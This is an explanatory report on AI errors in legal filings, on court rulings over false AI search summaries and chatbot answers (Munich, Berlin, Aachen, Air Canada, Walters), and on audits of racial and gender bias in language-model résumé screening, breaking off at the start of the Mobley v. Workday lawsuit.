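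The justices of Georgia's Supreme Court questioned Leslie about the bad citations at a hearing in March 2026. She said she did not believe they were in the version she submitted. Nine days later, in response to a written order, she acknowledged that she had used AI and had not checked its citations. She identified twelve more bad citations in her earlier briefs and withdrew nine from her brief to the Supreme Court. She listed Bryant v. State as a case that did not support her argument, but the justices found that it did not appear to exist.

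In *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) suspended Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court for six months and required 12 extra hours of training. The court cancelled the trial court's order, barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the new one, and urged trial judges to check proposed orders carefully. It did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial, so the other side's errors left her waiting for another ruling.

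The justices disagreed about whether the district attorney's office was also to blame. The majority admonished the office because Leslie had filed the briefs on its behalf. Two justices dissented from the admonishment, arguing that a district attorney must be able to trust her staff and that this one had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

The second case, Leiske v. Kidd, was a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with a generative AI tool without checking the citations, and he filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions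 of the cases.

The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. Brinsa writes that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and that the court ordered the lawyer alone to pay $2,500. In Mata, the firm shared the penalty. Sparing a firm that has trained its staff gives other firms a reason to train theirs, although the training did not prevent the error in this case.

All the cases in the Delaware brief were real, so looking up the citations would not have revealed a problem. An Oregon judge had already called a similar "correction" a coverup in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, where the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them.

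### Why legal research tools still make mistakes

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell tools that retrieve documents from their legal databases before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 questions. They wrote or collected the questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not select ones the tools got wrong. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts, recent changes in the law and simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption.

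The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a source. Another grader independently marked 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
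| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated in nearly half of its responses, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

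Retrieval makes invented cases less likely because the model can copy citations from a database of real ones. But the model still has to describe each case in its own words. A judgment usually sets out both sides' arguments and the lower court's reasoning before the court's own conclusion, and a model can easily confuse them. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States for the opposite of what the court had held. Reasoning errors like this contributed to 61% of the tool's hallucinations.

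The search can also retrieve the wrong cases. Such systems typically look for text that resembles the question, and a case from the wrong state, or one that a later court has overruled, may resemble it closely. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. When asked about notable opinions by Luther Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real case by a different judge.

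LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this could be true only if "hallucination" meant a link to a document that does not exist. By that standard, a tool that linked every answer to Brown v. Board of Education, the school segregation case, would be free of hallucinations even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

The tests date from spring 2024 and used deliberately difficult questions, so the figures do not describe today's products or ordinary use. In April 2026, however, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. In that case, United States v. Farris, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. Hicks reports that when Harvey, another legal AI company, recently tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes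 relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

### Why people keep filing them

More people now use AI for legal work. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms had used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Many users have also never heard of Mata, particularly people without lawyers, who may have no affordable alternative to AI. People without lawyers are the largest group in the database, and law firm policies and bar association training don't reach them.

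Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations have persisted even though judges' orders, ethics opinions and courses have warned lawyers about them. In Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, a Mississippi case from December 2025, a judge disqualified lawyers who had attended training and whose firm had misused AI in five other cases, according to Charlotin.

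One reason is the time that checking takes. Confirming that 30 citations exist might take a few minutes, but reading the 30 decisions for ten minutes each would take five hours, which could use up most of the time the tool had saved. A lawyer who believes that a product is hallucination-free has even less reason to do this. Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers must choose between checking everything, which defeats much of the purpose of using the tools, and trusting tools whose error rates the vendors have not published.

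Time pressure probably contributes, but it does not explain every case. Schwartz had obtained an extra month to reply to Avianca. He said the invented decisions convinced him because they had names, judges and detailed facts, and that he never considered that the program could have made them up. But lawyers facing a penalty have an interest in seeming naive, and Castel rejected part of this explanation.

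Lawyers do not always check their citations even after being caught. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer cited six invented cases, then cited more after the other side exposed them. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 false citations. In June 2026 Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt reported that a corrected brief from lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation contained further invented cases. Such errors are predictable if a lawyer repairs a brief with the same tool under greater pressure.

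### What courts have tried

Most financial penalties are small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in Couvrette. These figures include both fines and payments towards the other side's legal fees. Only 116 of the entries recorded a professional sanction, such as suspension or referral to a disciplinary body.

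Courts also treat similar conduct differently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that one federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissent called for sanctions. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reports that another judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI. The judge in Billups ordered an audit of all the lawyers' past filings, which could find errors that nobody had noticed.

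Many judges reduce the penalty for lawyers who admit the error quickly. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 sanctioned cases and found that judges repeatedly described an admission as the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers in Lnu v. Blanche $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that an earlier admission and apology might have brought a lighter sanction. Such leniency can shorten the dispute once someone finds an error, but does little to prevent errors.

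Other courts have tried rules that apply before filing. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check but does not make them accurate. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026, requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a certification rule. In federal court, signing a filing already certifies a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11, so a second certificate may serve mainly as a reminder.

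Little evidence shows which of these measures works. The fall in new cases during 2026 coincided with tougher sanctions, new rules, better models and wider use of search, and data from the database are not enough to separate their effects. A better test would compare filings before and after Florida's rule with filings from the same periods in a state that made no change, checking a random sample instead of waiting for opponents to complain.

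It is clearer how automatic checking would work. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that employs Hicks, runs a free service that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. A court could run every filing through such a service on arrival, including those from people without lawyers. The service would have flagged Varghese within seconds, but it would have passed the Delaware brief because it only checks whether citations exist. Someone still has to read the cases to find out whether they support the argument.

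## Google's AI Overviews and the Munich liability ruling

In May 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for a false AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes and Google places above the ordinary search results. A lawyer who signs a brief promises the court that someone has checked it, but nobody makes that promise to a person who searches for a company on Google and reads the AI Overview.

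### How a search summary is made

LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, described how AI Overviews work in a judgment on perfume advertising. The search engine finds pages that match the query, and a language model summarises them under Google's instructions. The interface attaches links to parts of the text and shows the source pages in a box beside it. AI Mode, a separate tab, works similarly but lets the user ask follow-up questions. The model writes a new text for every search, so two people who type the same words may read different answers, and someone who complains about an answer may be unable to reproduce it.

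Errors can start with a bad source. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, one suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, advice that came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Both summaries were faithful to their sources, so a more faithful model would not have prevented the errors. Google's remedies included limiting the use of satire and users' posts as sources.

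A summary can also be false even when all its sources are true. A search for a company's name and the word "scam" tends to return pages about scams. If few of them concern that company, the closest match may be a warning about a company with a similar name, and the model may confuse the two companies.

Finally, the model may add a claim that none of the pages contains. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi for the New York Times. With the Gemini 3 model, AI Overviews answered correctly 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers. So about half of all answers were correct but unsupported, and about 40% were both correct and supported. Readers who followed the links would often be unable to tell a correct answer from an invented one.

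### Two publishers and a false scam warning

The Munich case involved a publishing house that runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word when someone typed the shop's name.

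The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to two other companies and listed features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search on 26 January produced a similar text, with the added claim that customers received unexpected bills after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

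The publishers had no connection with either company. The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews. One of the two companies has a name much like the shop's, which may explain the confusion. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning as their first source, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop showing the text. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used to resubmit the complaint. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

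Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that an injunction was no longer necessary. The improvement suggests that the confusion was partly a model error that Google could reduce. But Google had not signed a binding promise to stop, backed by a penalty, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims.

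On 28 May the court granted most of the preliminary injunction the publishers had requested, a provisional order that requires less evidence than a full trial. The order forbids Google from repeating the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and is not limited to Germany. Google had to pay 80% of the court fees and each publisher 10%. The case did not involve damages, so the judges did not have to decide how much the publishers had lost in sales because of the false warning.

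### Why the judges treated the text as Google's own

German law allows people to demand that anyone who causes a violation of their rights end it, even if that person is not at fault. It distinguishes between direct interferers, who cause the violation themselves, and indirect interferers, who contribute to someone else's violation. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers. Search engines had to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation, because they could not check every page they listed and people could not make sense of the internet without them. Google relied on this decision and on a 2013 ruling about autocomplete.

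Munich Regional Court I (2026) gave three main reasons for treating Google as a direct interferer instead. First, the overview presented the results in its own words and structure, beginning by confirming the accusation and ending with advice. Second, and more importantly, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made, including the connection between the publishers and the other companies. Third, a narrower rule would leave a gap in the law. The publishers could not sue the source websites, which had never accused them of anything, and if Google had to remove only obviously unlawful statements, nobody would be responsible for false ones that took some investigation to disprove.

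The judges also found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to overviews. Ordinary links already make the internet usable, so an overview is a convenience. Google can compare its own text with the pages it used, without contacting the people who wrote them. In this case, the check would have been simple because the first source did not name the publishers.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not generally excuse the person who made it. Similarly, because some people read only the front page of a newspaper, German press law can hold the publisher liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that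 if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

The publishers did not win on every claim. The court considered each one separately, as either an assertion of fact or an opinion:

| Claim about the publishers | Treated as | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Forbidden | It rested on the false link to other companies |
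| Connected with those companies | Fact | Forbidden | An affidavit showed no connection |
| Lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Forbidden | Customer reviews did not describe unwitting subscriptions |
| Send bills after supposed telephone calls (shop's owner only) | Fact | Forbidden | The source concerned another business |
| Demand payment twice, change names, withhold digital content, ignore customers | Fact | Forbidden | Google could not prove the claims |
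| Work with a particular debt collector | Fact | Allowed | The publishers had to disprove it and did not |
| Sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Possible inference | Allowed | The court found it in neither overview |

German law protects opinions even when they are poorly argued, but gives them less weight when they are based on false facts. The court gave Google's opinion even less weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

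The last row of the table seems to show a mistake by the court. The first overview ends by warning of a known scheme that sells subscriptions "auf unseriöse Weise" ("in a dubious way") and engages in debt collection. This is almost word for word the statement that the judges could not find. The mistake does not affect the rest of their reasoning, but the publishers may have lost one of their claims because of it.

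### The appeal and the objections

Google told The Decoder that the decision was "not yet final" and that its overviews reflect information already on the web. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. The appeal goes to Munich's Higher Regional Court, whose decision on a preliminary injunction cannot be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure. The Federal Court could consider the dispute only if the parties also fought a full case.

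One objection to the ruling is that no company can guarantee correct answers. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could withdraw overviews from Germany, but a chatbot company that withdrew its answers would have nothing left to offer, and some might leave countries that adopted the Munich rule. However, the injunction covers only particular claims about two publishers, and Google had received two complaints before the case began. The judges left open whether Google must check an overview only after someone reports a problem. If the duty were limited in that way, a chatbot company would have to handle complaints well but would not have to guarantee correct answers.

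A second objection is that shoppers would lose some useful warnings if overviews omitted every unproven complaint. Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which customers described paid subscriptions that had not arrived, unjustified payment reminders and poor service, so some of the overview's claims resembled what people had written about the publishers. The court required Google to prove those claims because they could damage the publishers' reputation, but a search company can rarely establish whether a customer's order arrived. Reporting that several reviewers complain of late deliveries would probably be safer than asserting that the shop does not deliver, since the court objected to Google turning reviews into statements of its own.

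The Berlin judgment, issued four days after the Munich one, gives Google its best legal argument. A perfume company wanted to stop overviews from naming its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks itself. It reasoned that an ordinary user understands an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It also reasoned that the content depends on what other people have published and that Google does not steer it.

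SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, argues that they need not conflict. Trademark liability depends on whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. The Berlin overviews also stayed close to the linked pages, whereas the Munich ones included invented claims. These differences explain the different results, but the courts still disagreed about control. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google can influence its algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought it had no decisive influence on what those algorithms wrote. Both are partly right, since Google chooses the model and its instructions but not each sentence.

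Another court has since followed Munich. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that a doctor in Aachen learned on 28 August 2026 that AI Mode attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He told Google the same day, but it declined to act. It also ignored or rejected a lawyer's warning in September, and the Aachen court prohibited the statements on 24 September. The judges remarked that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. Because Google knew about the error and had refused to correct it, the doctor might have won even under a rule that made Google liable only after notice.

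Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability for AI statements, although he does not discuss the Berlin ruling. He cites a September 2025 Frankfurt decision in a surgeon's case against Google. The court accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, but the surgeon lost because the overview was not actually false, according to the trade site PPC Land. He also cites a May 2026 decision by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which also rests on competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore consider responsibility for AI statements in that case first.

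### Air Canada's chatbot and the American lawsuits

A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument about checking links two years earlier, in Moffatt v. Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

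Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling shows little about language models, because the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release and the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. But the tribunal's reasoning applies to any automated answer, and it is easier to apply than the Munich ruling because the airline was giving information about its own fares.

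American plaintiffs face a harder task because they usually have to show that the company was at fault. In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon realised that the accusation was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and he had not done so. He had suffered no financial loss.

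The argument that readers were warned and could check the output helped OpenAI in Georgia but not Google in Munich. This is partly because the facts differed. The journalist in the Georgia case had the original complaint and did not publish the accusation, but anyone considering an order from Verlagshaus24 could have read the overview and gone elsewhere. The remedies also differed, since Walters wanted money for past harm and the publishers wanted Google to stop.

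Wolf River Electric v. Google is closer to the Munich case. The Minnesota solar company sued in 2025 over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, which is the kind of loss Walters could not show. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, it will generally need to prove only negligence.

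Other disputes have ended without a ruling on the main question. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after its assistant falsely linked him to the Capitol riot, and he sued Google that October over other false claims. By late 2025, no American defamation case about an AI statement had reached a jury. Courts also had yet to decide how far Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, applies to AI statements. A company can use that law more easily if its model repeats a web page than if the model makes up an accusation.

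### How often answers about the news are wrong

Lawsuits reveal individual errors but not how common they are. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC measured how often AI assistants make errors when answering questions about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They checked each answer's accuracy and sources, and whether it separated fact from opinion and gave enough context.

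They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. A fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. The 45% figure is more than twice the share with major accuracy problems, so it does not mean that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time.

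Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sources. The companies all had access to much the same public web, so the gap probably reflects differences in both the models and the way the products search and cite. The broadcasters have an interest in showing that assistants misuse their work, but they know their own reporting well enough to spot errors. They tested consumer products from mid-2025, and models have since improved on difficult factual questions. The study did not cover AI Overviews, so its results cannot be compared directly with Oumi's 91%.

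### Placement, tone and corrections

Google's defence depends on users following the links, but the position of the overview makes this less likely. In a 2025 study of Americans' browsing, the Pew Research Center found that users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one. The kind of search may explain part of the difference, since a simple factual question may need no further reading. In the Munich case, the linked sources did not mention the company, so even a careful user would have got little help from them.

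The answer's tone was also much stronger than the sources supported. A worried customer may type "Verlagshaus24 scam" as a question, and the overview answered "Yes". Google's autocomplete had supplied the accusation, and its model then confirmed it. An answer that began "A law firm warns about a company with a similar name" would have taken no more space and let the customer see the evidence.

A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not have done this, because the same notice appears with both true and false answers. A warning is useful when it concerns a specific claim, such as a note that only one page supports the claim or that the page is about another firm. Companies have mixed legal incentives to add warnings. General disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia. In Munich, the lack of any warning counted against Google, but the judges also doubted that a feature everyone had to double-check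 would be worth much.

Google has commercial reasons to give direct answers, which save users time, keep them on its page and help it compete with chatbots that already answer in full sentences. In the Berlin case, some searches showed advertisements for perfumes and their imitations directly above the overview. The court found no evidence that the overviews favoured Google's advertisers, and the links in them were unpaid. Google did not need to distort any answer to benefit, because a page that holds users' attention is worth more to advertisers.

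Some of the harm falls on the websites that supply the information. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an overview appeared. In June 2025 a group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission about lost traffic and revenue. If such sites earn too little to continue, Google will have fewer good pages to summarise in future overviews.

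Checking every claim against its source before showing it would also take a lot of computing, and by Oumi's figures, withholding every unsupported answer would remove more than half of the correct ones. Google could instead reserve the strictest check for answers that accuse a named person or business of wrongdoing. In the Munich case, even searching the first source for the publishers' names would have revealed the problem.

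AI Overviews are harder to correct than ordinary search results, where Google can remove a link. An overview has no fixed text to delete, and the Aachen doctor found similar claims when he used other search terms. Google would have to record that someone else was convicted and check new answers about the doctor against that record, however users word their queries. Someone at Google would also have to read his first email, which gave the company the facts four weeks before the court ordered it to stop.

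## Screening job applicants: résumé experiments and the Workday lawsuit

Unlike the doctor in Aachen, who could read what Google's AI Mode had written about him, job applicants usually can't see how a screening tool scored them or anyone else, so one rejection tells them little about whether the tool is biased. Researchers therefore use correspondence audits, in which they submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of race, sex or another trait. Audits of language models have produced conflicting results. In Mobley v. Workday, an American lawsuit over hiring software, the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

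### How a small score difference affects interviews

Economists first used these audits on human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, giving some a name common among White Americans and others a name common among Black Americans. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the White-associated names received about 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger audit, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies, and found a gap of 1.6 points.

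A language model often returns a score, and the employer then decides how high a score earns an interview. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Applications with one set of names average 70, and identical applications with another set average 69. The cut-off determines how much the missing point matters:

| Cut-off | Interviewed, average 70 | Interviewed, average 69 | Gap | Second rate as a share of the first |
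|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.0 points | 92% |
| 80 | 15.9% | 13.6% | 2.3 points | 86% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 points | 79% |

As the cut-off rises, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but the second group's chance of being selected falls relative to the first group's. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. Under this rule, the same model with the same scores passes at cut-offs of 70 and 80 but fails at 90.

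### What the experiments found

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and a search tool can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. These percentages show how consistent the preference was but give little indication of its size.

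An and colleagues asked chat models to score résumés instead. In their preprint, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT gave higher average scores to candidates who were female or Black than to similar White men. The version published in 2025 covered about 361,000 invented résumés and found that models favoured women but gave Black men lower scores. Both results can be true because a group combining all women with Black men can have a higher average than White men even if the Black men score lower. The published paper estimates that the biases could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off.

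In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler and colleagues took real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and altered details that suggest race or gender, such as the name. They reported moderate disparities, which mostly persisted when they changed the application materials or the wording of the task. According to Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), the disparities favoured women and minorities.

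Gao and colleagues compared the most models, 14. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictional candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager, assessed one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. The researchers set the temperature to zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

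Only pairs in which the model accepted one candidate and rejected the other affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The model treated both candidates the same in the other 94% of pairs. It rejected candidates with Black-associated names about a quarter more often than those with White-associated names, though the gap looks small because it accepted 91% of all candidates.

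The table gives the results for half of the models. A positive number indicates a gap in favour of White-associated or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Release date in the study | Share accepted in race test | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
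| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

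Vohra and Ravikiran found even less when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White-associated and other names remained significant after correction. In hiring, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference the researchers report as too uncertain to count as a finding. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, also indistinguishable from zero.

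To test whether their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method reliably recovered disparities of 0.25 of a position or more, but not smaller ones like those in dispute. A later extension ruled out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 of a position for Black-associated names in hiring. Smaller penalties remain possible, as do penalties in lending and triage.

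### Why the results conflict

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement, since GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors gave opposite results on the same résumés. The type of model probably matters too. Developers train chat models with human ratings that discourage overt prejudice, but they train embedding models only to place similar texts close together. Because a name is part of the text, it can move a résumé closer to a job advert or further from it. None of these experiments compared an embedding model with a chat model on the same résumés.

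Studies also measure different outcomes. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups when comparing job candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested an explanation from Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority claimants when rating requests individually but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. They did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage.

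Candidate order had the largest effect on rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. The first candidate in a list gained 0.11 of a position. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the two estimates were too imprecise to show that order matters more. If an audit always lists White-associated names first, some of the racial bias it measures could therefore be an effect of order.

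A model may also decide differently when asked for a one-word answer, as in Gao and colleagues' study, than when allowed to compare each requirement with the résumé. The small rating advantage for Black-associated names shrank when Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason first, though they call this test exploratory.

The choice of names affects the result because a name can suggest class, age or foreign birth as well as race. Gao and colleagues took some of their names from Bertrand and Mullainathan, whose study is so well known that the models have probably seen it in training. Models can also recognise an audit from its design. Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications with different names, and it always ranked them equal. When asked about the purpose of the request, it described a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But applications that differed only in a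 hobby also tied, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference.

Comparing scores only between groups can miss an effect that names have on every group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested résumés without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. If an employer removed names from only some résumés, such a model could treat applicants differently even if it had no racial or gender bias.

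Researchers can also introduce errors. In one of their checks, Vohra and Ravikiran first found that applications with Black-associated names scored 0.32 points lower. The two groups of names were on different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared scores for the same applications.

None of these studies rules out bias against other groups. In Mohammad and Sheikh's simulated decisions, the gaps between Muslim and non-Muslim cases were far larger than any racial gap in the table.

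### Post-training and the reversed gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first replaced the prejudice models learned from pretraining text with a preference for minority names, and that models then moved closer to neutrality as methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, with the gap going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-associated names, so the industry shows no clear move towards neutrality.

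The evidence for post-training as the cause is also indirect. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, and later models differ from it in pretraining text and size as well as post-training. Gao and colleagues point out that models favouring White-associated names also tend to favour men, which would fit a common cause. But the correlation is about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, and it falls to about −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is removed. A better test would give the same résumés to one model before and after each stage of post-training, which is possible with a fully published model such as Olmo 3.

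*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compares 12 models from four families. The newer models matched candidates to jobs more accurately, but some implicit biases remained. The study also measured bias based on education, which can be a proxy for race. For example, a model that ignores applicants' names may still respond to the mention of a historically Black college.

Whether a reversed gap is fair depends partly on what happens after screening. If a model favours Black applicants by one point and human interviewers then favour White ones by 1.6, the two biases partly cancel out in the totals but affect different people. A Black applicant called Emily Walsh gains nothing from a model that responds to distinctively Black names, and still faces the interviewer's prejudice. A White applicant rejected because of his name has unfairly lost an interview. The size of the correction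 would also depend on which model the employer used, and could change with the next update.

Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair. American employment law is mostly consistent with this view, because it protects individuals of every race. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard to prove discrimination. An employer that wants to reach more Black applicants can advertise more widely without scoring identical résumés differently.

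### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect, process and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He sued Workday in February 2023, saying employers had rejected him for all of the more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its platform since 2017. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

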